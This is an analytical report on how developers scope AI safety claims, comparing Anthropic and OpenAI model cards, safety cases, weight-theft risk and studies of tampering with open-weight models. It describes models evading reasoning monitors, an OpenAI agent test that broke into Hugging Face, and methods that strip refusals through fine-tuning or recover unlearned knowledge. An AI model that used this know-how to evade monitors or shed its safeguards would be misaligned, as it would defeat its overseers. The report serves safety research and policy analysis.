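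Anthropic changed a safeguard on Fable 5 within days of launch, while the weights and the name stayed the same. A researcher who asked the model about training language models on launch day might have received deliberately weakened answers without knowing it. A few days later, the same questions would have produced a notice and an answer from Opus. A test result from that week therefore needs a date as well as a model name. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard, saying it was no longer relevant.

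The 25 June update to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) changed "low" to "very low" in the executive summary's description of the risk from misalignment. The detailed section, on page 52, had used "very low" from the start, and the changelog presents the change as a correction. For the 16 days before the update, people who read only the summary saw a higher estimate of the risk than the detailed section gave.

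Changelogs like these are useful because they show readers what has changed, but they don't cover changes from one model's card to the next, which can be harder to spot. In April, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons was whether the model could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models had already crossed it, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June the threshold was whether the model could stand in for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic concluded both times that its model had not crossed the threshold, but the June conclusion was based on a somewhat different threshold.

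The estimate for known weapons shifted as well, from "very low but not negligible" in April to "low but still not negligible" in June. This may be because Fable 5 went to everyone, while Mythos Preview had gone to a few partners. Anthropic doesn't give that reason and calls its analysis very similar to that in previous cards.

According to notices above the launch post, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored it. The company could therefore still switch the models off for everybody.

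### Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic released a successor in the same two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again reports that both have identical weights, and each section names the configuration that Anthropic tested.

The boundaries have moved, though. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, so the public configuration now includes some of the dual-use work. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos 5.1, but every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a human to review. "Available only to vetted users" would therefore be a poor summary, because the vetting condition now applies only to direct access. The wider access may well be safe, since a scanner accepts fewer kinds of request than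 a chat window does.

In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but in the methods section it describes the model as having "no safeguards". The summary probably refers to the version customers receive, and the methods section to the version Anthropic tested. If so, someone assessing a biology company's access would need to know that Anthropic tested a less guarded system than the company will use.

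In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests. The original June summary also used the word "low", but by mistake, so anyone comparing that version with the September summary would have seen no change.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's own risk framework. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. The rating describes what the model can do, so adding a filter doesn't change it.

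OpenAI limited both who could use Astra and what they could do with it. It first offered the model to organisations in an access programme called Daybreak, and planned to extend it within days to paying ChatGPT users and software developers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities further, saying in a post before the release that a group of testers would have them first and that a defensive programme, Daybreak Blue, would follow.

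OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. It also surrounded the model with misuse protections, and with monitoring that can stop activity that may be unauthorised. Campus Technology also lists stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), which protect OpenAI's custody of the model.

In July, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test. OpenAI writes in its pre-release post that, judging by later tests, the safeguards it was then using in its public products would have prevented this. If so, a safety claim about the public products could have been correct without covering the incident, because the company's internal tests ran in a different configuration. The incident involved no failure of custody and no outside customer to vet.

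Astra's card also discloses a known weakness in a safeguard, as clause 7 of M's statement did for the filters. One of OpenAI's monitors reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI reports, in both the card and a separate safety overview, that models of Astra's class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. In general, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety restrictions.

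Anthropic gave its two configurations different names, while OpenAI calls both the public version and the testers' version "Astra". A single name is simpler for customers, but it means a claim such as "Astra refuses to write exploits" can be true of one version and false of the other.

### Cards that expect a different kind of control

xAI's card for one of its Grok models relies on input filters in the company's API and on a fixed system prompt, the standing instructions set by the host. Results obtained with this prompt apply to the model and prompt together. Someone who copied the weights could write a similar prompt, but a person with bad intentions would have no reason to.

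In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for anyone to download. It called the accompanying document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems around the models. OpenAI warns in the card that determined attackers could train the refusals away or train the models directly for harm, and that it would then be unable to add safeguards or withdraw access. It also tells businesses that they may need to add their own protections to match those in its hosted products.

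A claim that depended on filters, approved users or unmodified weights would therefore have been useless from the day of release. OpenAI instead made a claim about ability, reporting that the larger model, as released, did not reach the company's "High" risk level for biological and chemical weapons, hacking or AI self-improvement, and that it stayed below that level for weapons and hacking even after OpenAI's own adversarial fine-tuning. That test may not have been hard enough, but the claim does cover the cases that worry people most about M: a copy in a stranger's possession and a copy that the stranger has retrained.

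OpenAI could make this claim only because the model was weak enough. Anthropic could not have made it about Mythos 5, because Anthropic estimates that the model can significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards in place.

### Are limited claims useful?

The best argument for limited claims is that they can be specific enough to disprove. One good jailbreak could refute the claim that Fable 5 gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8, and the UK AI Security Institute was able to look for one. The institute would have had little to test if Anthropic had written only that its new model was responsible or secure. Separate results for the unguarded model also show how much depends on the safeguards. On ExploitBench, roughly half of what Mythos 5 can do is beyond Opus 4.8, and the safeguards are supposed to keep Fable 5's users from reaching that half.

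Stated limits also help companies that build on a model. A security firm learns from the June card that it should not rely on Fable 5 for offensive testing, and that Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 through a verification programme. A software developer learns that a flagged request may fail without a substitute answer. The limit stated in Anthropic's April analysis showed which question the company had to reopen when it expanded access from a few partners to the general public. Anthropic did so in its discussion of rival developers and governments.

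The usual objection to safety claims with stated conditions is that people drop the conditions when they repeat the claim. Anthropic's launch post opens by calling Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use". It mentions the classifiers and the switch to Opus 4.8 two paragraphs later, and the data retention rule much further down. "Made safe" suggests that something was added, and the post explains thoroughly what that was, but people are most likely to quote the opening sentence.

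Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* is a clearer example. Its headline states no conditions, but the article explains that OpenAI had blocked abilities such as exploit creation "for now" and that trusted users would eventually get access to more complex work. A headline can include the condition, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) does. A LessWrong review, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, also preserves the distinction, saying early on that the two are the same model except for the classifiers on Fable.

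Developers' later documents can also omit conditions stated in earlier ones. The June card warned that a state might steal the weights, but the paragraph on novel weapons near the start of the September card does not repeat that warning. It reports that Mythos 5.1 has not crossed the threshold and that Anthropic applied the same expanded safeguards as before. In June, Anthropic promised to discuss the remaining risk in a Risk Report, which it published in August, so it may have moved the warning there rather than dropped it. A reader who starts with the newest card will have to know to check the older card or the report.

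These examples show that conditions get lost, but not how often, or whether anyone made a worse decision as a result. If a claim is false without its conditions, the developer could reduce this risk by stating the main ones in the same sentence, as M's developer did, so that anyone who quotes the sentence also quotes them.

### The documents compared

In the table, a condition is "stated" if the developer cites it, or a safeguard that enforces it, to support its assessment. A condition is "implied" if it follows from how the developer offers or tests the model, and "absent" if the claim does not depend on it.

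| Document | Configuration | Users | Custody of the weights | No further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Stated: classifiers against known weapons | Stated: selected partners, for cybersecurity | Stated: controls against theft | Implied: tests cover Anthropic's own versions |
| Anthropic, Fable 5, June 2026 | Stated: classifiers, with Opus 4.8 as substitute | Absent: open to the public under terms of service | Stated, with a warning about state theft | Implied: tests cover Anthropic's own versions |
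| Anthropic, Mythos 5, June 2026 | Stated, but the lifted safeguards vary by programme | Stated: vetted partners | Stated, with the same warning | Implied: tests cover Anthropic's own versions |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Stated, with two descriptions of Mythos 5.1 | Stated for direct access to Mythos 5.1; absent for Fable 5.1 | Stated: controls against theft | Implied: tests cover Anthropic's own versions |
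| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Stated: refusals, misuse protections and monitoring | Stated for the most advanced hacking abilities | Implied: OpenAI hosts the model and encrypts checkpoints | Implied: OpenAI hosts the model |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss, August 2025 | Absent: others choose the safeguards | Absent: anyone may download the models | Absent: anyone may hold a copy | Absent: the claim covers versions that OpenAI retrained to be harmful |

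"Absent" is a strength in the gpt-oss row, because a claim that doesn't depend on deployment conditions can still hold without them. For the hosted models, the last column is the weakest. Developers explain in detail which filters are running and who may log in, but leave readers to infer that the results apply to the weights as tested. Anthropic's experiments on a version without harmlessness safeguards come closest to filling this gap, because they give some idea of what a copy could do with its refusals removed, though not what it could do if it were also taught something new.

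## What must be true for restricted access to support a claim

When a developer restricts access to M and calls it safe, the claim depends equally on test results from the hosted service and on the assumption that nobody can use M anywhere else. Developers publish a good deal about the tests but offer much less support for the assumption. Engineers in older industries set out such reasoning in a document called a safety case, which makes missing support easier to see.

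### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, quotes a standard definition that ends "for a given application in a given operating environment". According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had mostly shown that they followed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

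Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", and the scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model. The objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. Anyone with a free account can use the model through the developer's interface, while an AI assistant watches for violations. The sketch allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. If changes go beyond those allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case. Buhl and colleagues also want the scope to state whether the developer will release the weights, and which later changes, such as fine-tuning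 or wider access, would call for an update.

### Why custody is an assumption

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for context, assumptions and evidence. Context only identifies the system the claim is about, so a developer can describe it badly, but no experiment could prove it false. For M, the context includes version 1.0 of the weights, the hosted service and version 2 of the filters.

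An assumption is a statement about the world that the argument depends on but does not prove, so it can be false. Evidence is a record of what people observed, such as the results of six weeks of attacks on the filters.

"The weights stay in custody" looks like context, because developers list it beside the service and the filters. It is really an assumption, and it could be false today without anyone at the company knowing. M's argument has this form:

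1. Approved users get no meaningful help with task X through the hosted service.
2. Nobody can use M in any other way.
3. Therefore M gives nobody meaningful help with task X.

Step 1 is the conditional claim that M is safe if the conditions hold. Step 3 is the unconditional claim that M is safe as released, whatever happens to it afterwards. The developer needs step 2 to get from step 1 to step 3. Testers who attack the filters produce evidence for step 1, but they don't learn whether a contractor could copy the weights.

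For step 2, the developer would need a list of everyone who can read the weights, a log of every copy, and the results of hiring people to try to steal one. Having no known thefts would be weaker evidence of security than it seems, because most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024).

The developer can't reuse the evidence for step 1 if step 2 is false. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer evaluates one model before release, while strangers can turn a downloaded copy into many derivatives that might fail the same evaluation. Toh and Jain argue against publishing the weights of the most capable models, but a stolen copy raises the same problem.

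As with clause 10, a developer has to weigh the benefits of being open about custody against the risk of helping thieves. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, addresses this by grading a document's quality separately from confidence in its evidence. M's developer could earn a good grade for naming the attackers it had planned for and explaining what it had withheld, but confidence would still be low if outsiders had checked none of it. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries verify and enforce security standards, with the aim of doing the same for AI.

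Critics say that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. A polished case for M that took step 2 for granted would be a good example of what the critics fear.

### How much risk comes from escape

A simple formula gives some idea of how much step 2 matters. Let h be the chance that the weights escape during some period, such as a year. Then

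total risk = (1 − h) × risk inside scope + h × risk outside scope.

"Risk" here means the chance that somebody uses M to cause a named serious harm during the period. Suppose, using invented figures, that this risk is 0.1% while the developer keeps custody and 5% after an escape, and that h is 3%. Custody then contributes 0.97 × 0.1%, or 0.097%, and escape contributes 0.03 × 5%, or 0.15%. The total is about 0.25%, of which about 60% comes from escape. A developer that reported only the 0.1% would give a correct conditional figure but omit most of the risk.

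The two parts are equal when h is about 2%. Above that, better filters have limited value, since even perfect filters would leave a total of 0.15% in this example. Halving the risk inside the scope would lower the total to about 0.20%, while halving h would lower it to about 0.17%.

The same formula can be written as

total risk = risk inside scope + h × (risk outside scope − risk inside scope).

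The conditional claim omits the second term. If M could not help with X even without its safeguards, the two risks would be the same, so the term would be zero and custody wouldn't matter. OpenAI made roughly this claim for gpt-oss. To promise a total below 0.15% for M, the developer would have to show that its security keeps h below about 1%.

At a yearly chance of 3%, the chance of at least one escape over three years is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%.

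The most important thing the formula leaves out is that nobody can reverse a leak. A developer that applies it afresh each year is assuming that it recovers any leaked file before the next year begins. On that assumption, a risk of 0.25% a year comes to about 0.74% over three years. The total rises to about 1.1%, roughly half as much again, if we assume that any leak happens at the start of a year and that a leaked copy brings the 5% risk in that year and every later one.

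The formula also treats all escapes alike, although an intelligence service might keep a stolen copy to itself while an angry employee might post one online. The risk outside the scope can fall as defenders prepare, or rise as people find better ways to retrain the model. The two parts may not be independent, because an intruder who can reach the weights may also be able to switch off the filters. The hardest figure to obtain is h.

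### RAND's security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. They defined five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to stop, and listed the minimum measures they thought each level would require, but they did not estimate h.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some of the measures |
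|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
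| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers specified for its level, but only that a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available. The SL2 threat model excludes insiders, even though RAND regards them as one of the biggest risks at that level.

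Work on the top level, SL5, has continued. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for that level, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report, proposes a national effort to reach it. Neither document is evidence that any developer has reached SL5.

A claimed level covers only part of h. Suppose, again with invented figures, that states account for 2.5 percentage points of M's 3% and everyone else for 0.5. A developer that reached SL3 and stopped everyone else completely would still face an h of 2.5%. In practice, it could not count on stopping everyone else, because many attempts that each have a small chance of success have a larger combined chance that at least one succeeds.

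The experts agreed fairly well about SL1 and SL2 and much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, and about whether to limit how fast data can leave the system. Such limits are appealing because one terabyte takes more than 11 days to leave at one megabyte per second. Opponents objected that the limits are ineffective and interfere with legitimate use.

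Even perfect custody would protect only the model file. RAND counts distillation, which trains a new model on the original's outputs, among its 38 attack methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the security levels to the ideas behind a model, some of which an employee could pass on in a brief conversation.

### What developers say about their own security

There is little public information about where developers fall on RAND's scale. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker described the levels and then gave a personal estimate, apparently of where the companies stand, because this was "not publicly stated anywhere".

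Anthropic has come closest to naming the attackers it plans for. In May 2025 it put into effect a security standard called ASL-3, meant to protect weights from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. The standard excluded states that target the company specifically, sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state. That is roughly SL3 without the insiders who are hardest to stop. Anthropic has since revised the policy that contains the standard, most recently in May 2026 (the version Samadi examined), so the exclusions may have changed. But its June 2026 warning about theft by states suggests that the gap in protection against them remained.

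Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's scale directly. It recommended about SL2 for models that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons, and about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets, so an outsider can't tell from them what level the company has reached. Nor can an outsider tell how secure GPT-6 Astra is just from the fact that its checkpoints are encrypted, because encryption may stop a thief who copies a disk without stopping an employee who has the key.

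M's developer could improve clause 3 by adding one sentence: "We have designed our security to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, and we make no claim about states." Readers could then see that the unconditional claim fails if a government tries hard enough to obtain M.

### How long the restriction has to hold

Restricting access to M matters less once anyone can download another model with the same abilities. How soon that happens depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

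Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better on an index combining many benchmarks. The lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

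Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more at the public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, since the people who run them often use outside hosts that may degrade an open model's performance.

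A general index is only a rough guide for a claim about hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking directly in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

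Later measurements don't settle whether the gap is closing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that lag for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's index for hacking. The British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on ExploitBench for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but scored far below the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

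On one reading, the lag makes restriction worthwhile. AISI describes it as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable tools without the safeguards. A short lag also makes the weights easier to protect, because the developer has to keep them safe for months rather than indefinitely. If the chance of escape is 3% a year, it is about 1% over four months and 1.8% over seven.

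The less hopeful reading is that the restriction soon stops mattering, because an attacker who can get most of the ability from an open model for a few dollars has little reason to steal the restricted one. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian report on tests by the company Vals, says that an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of hacking tasks on simulated company networks, while the OpenAI model reserved for trusted partners completed 81%. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for another OpenAI model.

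The right reading depends on whether the missing part matters for the harm in question. An average lag doesn't guarantee that open models will match a particular leap on schedule, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether they will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The closed models have also improved. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A restriction on Astra may therefore still keep an important capability from attackers. None of the hacking results shows how long a restriction on help with biological weapons would last.

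It is also doubtful that defenders can do enough in four to seven months. RAND's collected cases include the SamSam ransomware, whose operators attacked organisations between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw for which a patch had been available for more than two years. Companies that install updates promptly might gain a lot from a few months' warning, but many companies are slower to install them.

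M's own claim gets easier to meet as other available models improve, because its baseline includes them. Once an open model is as good as M, the claim might eventually be true even of a stolen copy, since the thief could have downloaded something just as good, although task X would by then be easier for everyone. With Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline, the claim would not get easier to meet as other models improve.

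Buhl and colleagues suggest giving a safety case a time limit, such as two years. For M, that would be too long if open models are only months behind. The developer could instead promise to review the claim as soon as an open-weight model matches M on the tests for X. At that point the developer might reasonably lift the restriction, since the people it was meant to stop could download a substitute. But the developer should not report that the risk from X has gone down.

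## Experiments on models whose weights are in other hands

Someone who copies M's weights gets none of its safeguards and has no reason to write replacements. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter with it, which may help people who want to run the model responsibly. But anyone who has the model can trivially disable the filter, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

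A test of a hosted model with its filters off shows roughly what a copy could do on the day it left the developer's control. The UK AI Security Institute ran a test of this kind in September 2026, using GPT-6 Astra in simulated break-ins.

A copied model still has its trained-in safeguards, at least until the holder tries to remove them. Researchers call changes to a model's weights or internal workings "tampering", whether careless or malicious. Most of their experiments use open-weight models, because those are the ones they can get.

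### What refusals leave in place

By 2023, researchers had shown that further training could cheaply undo the refusals of large open-weight models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Dombrowski and colleagues wanted to know how much danger those refusals had been preventing. They define the "safety gap" as the difference in what a released model will do for someone with harmful aims before and after its safeguards are removed.

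Ideally, they would have asked the models realistic questions about weapons and had experts mark the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself have helped an attacker. They used two substitutes instead. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous questions that the model answers rather than refuses, and for biology they wrote 283 of these with the help of another model. Accuracy is the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that lies close to the dangerous kind. Their estimate is the product of the two:

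effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance.

One study tested ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology questions as released, and with up to 95% without their safeguards. Removing the safeguards hardly changed their accuracy, so safety training had stopped the models from answering without removing their knowledge. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

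With these rounded figures, the largest model's score rises from about 0.04 (0.85 × 0.05) to as much as 0.81 (0.85 × 0.95). If the smallest model became equally compliant, it would reach only about 0.52. The increase is greater for larger models because they are more capable. But nearly all the released Llama models, large and small, scored below 0.05, so a tester who looked only at them would have seen almost no change as the hidden ability increased.

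The exact values are less informative than the comparisons. A model that guessed at random and never refused would still score 0.25, because WMDP questions have four possible answers. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their formula overstates the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in the test.

Removing safeguards through further training also made the Llama models' answers to ordinary trivia questions worse, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. A removal method that required no training left the quality of the answers almost unchanged. Altering a copy of M may therefore make it slightly worse, but can't be relied on to make it useless.

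Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, whose developers had used fairly ordinary safety training. The results are good evidence that refusals produced by such training do not survive tampering, but the researchers did not test models whose developers had tried to make the safeguards durable.

### OpenAI's worst case for gpt-oss

A developer can tamper with its own model as a test before publishing the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

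Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report those tests on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could train gpt-oss much further.

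OpenAI had used its latest safety training on gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% with further training. The model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and, separately, in hacking.

OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields, and with those of open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3). In biology, the altered model improved substantially. On one set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored about zero because it always refused, while the altered version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On the four biology tests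 that OpenAI ran itself, it beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a web browser.

Extra training added very little to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder, professional-level ones. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Removing the model's refusals could not help, because the released version had never refused these tests. Most of the model's mistakes had little to do with hacking, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches.

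Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on somebody else's network probably could not.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what people could already do with open-weight models. Both findings contributed to the decision to publish.

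A claim without conditions depends on the first finding, which had little room for error in biology. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biological and chemical risk. The tests also had gaps. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had originally filtered out. They tested a strong attacker but did not prove that nobody could do better. A downloaded copy also remains available indefinitely, so a conclusion reached with the training methods of August 2025 has to hold up against methods invented later.

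The second finding depends on comparison with other models. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already get elsewhere. This makes their estimate of the increase from gpt-oss more cautious. They also point out that judging each release by how much it adds can miss a series of small increases that together reach a dangerous level. M's claim has the same weakness, since its baseline includes other available models.

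### Keeping the knowledge out

Refusal training comes late in a model's development, after the model has learned most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first stage in which it reads an enormous collection of text. Later training can change how the model responds to a request without removing the facts it would need to answer, so someone who tampers with the model has to get past only the later training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

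Unlearning, which is meant to remove knowledge a model has already acquired, often has the same problem. A model may appear to have forgotten a subject and then recover it with a little more training, much faster than a model could learn it for the first time.

A developer can instead keep the dangerous material out of pretraining, which comes closest to a fail-closed limit among the trained-in safeguards.

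O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model. For the others, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the text. In a milder version, a small language model checked some of the flagged documents, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

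The researchers tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. They had found that anyone could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer. To reduce this problem, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering the models caused no apparent loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

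O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for about 10,000 more steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights) on roughly 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They reported that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the best existing defences, which trains a model so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it deals with harmful material.

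The experiment stopped at 10,000 steps, so it does not show how many steps it would take to overcome the resistance. Ten thousand steps is also less of a barrier than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two high-end processors for each attack, and they concede that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

An attacker might have more trouble finding suitable text. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, which contain only fairly harmless material. Instructions that would work in practice could be much harder to collect. But nobody knows how closely an attacker's success depends on the effort put into the data, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether data can be a meaningful obstacle.

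The filtered models also had no protection against a user who supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had a particular scientific abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this as long as nobody altered the weights. When the researchers combined further training with supplied documents, every defence they tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

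How serious this is depends on what the model adds to the documents. If a person can find the right paper with a search engine, the model may provide little extra help. But human experts search their own field more effectively than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues say they know of no direct test of whether a large model that is ignorant of a subject but can search the web does worse than a knowledgeable one on realistic tasks.

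### How much to filter, and which subjects

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss contains a less encouraging result for filtering. The company had filtered some hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. It had not made the same cuts for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability, so gpt-oss should have done worse at biology if the cuts had worked. Wallace and colleagues removed o4-mini's refusals for a fair comparison and found that the two models scored about the same.

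This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset leaves the model half of it to learn from, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed more than necessary. Wallace and colleagues also suggest that an attacker might gain little by putting the missing half back. Still, the comparison shows that "we filtered the training data" is a poor safety claim on its own. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed, which makes it hard to explain why one filter worked and another did not.

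How well filtering works also depends on the subject. It seems to work for broad areas of science that rely on precise facts found in a small share of documents. When other researchers filtered out toxic language and other harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to misuse than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a bad request, but may need some exposure to harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it.

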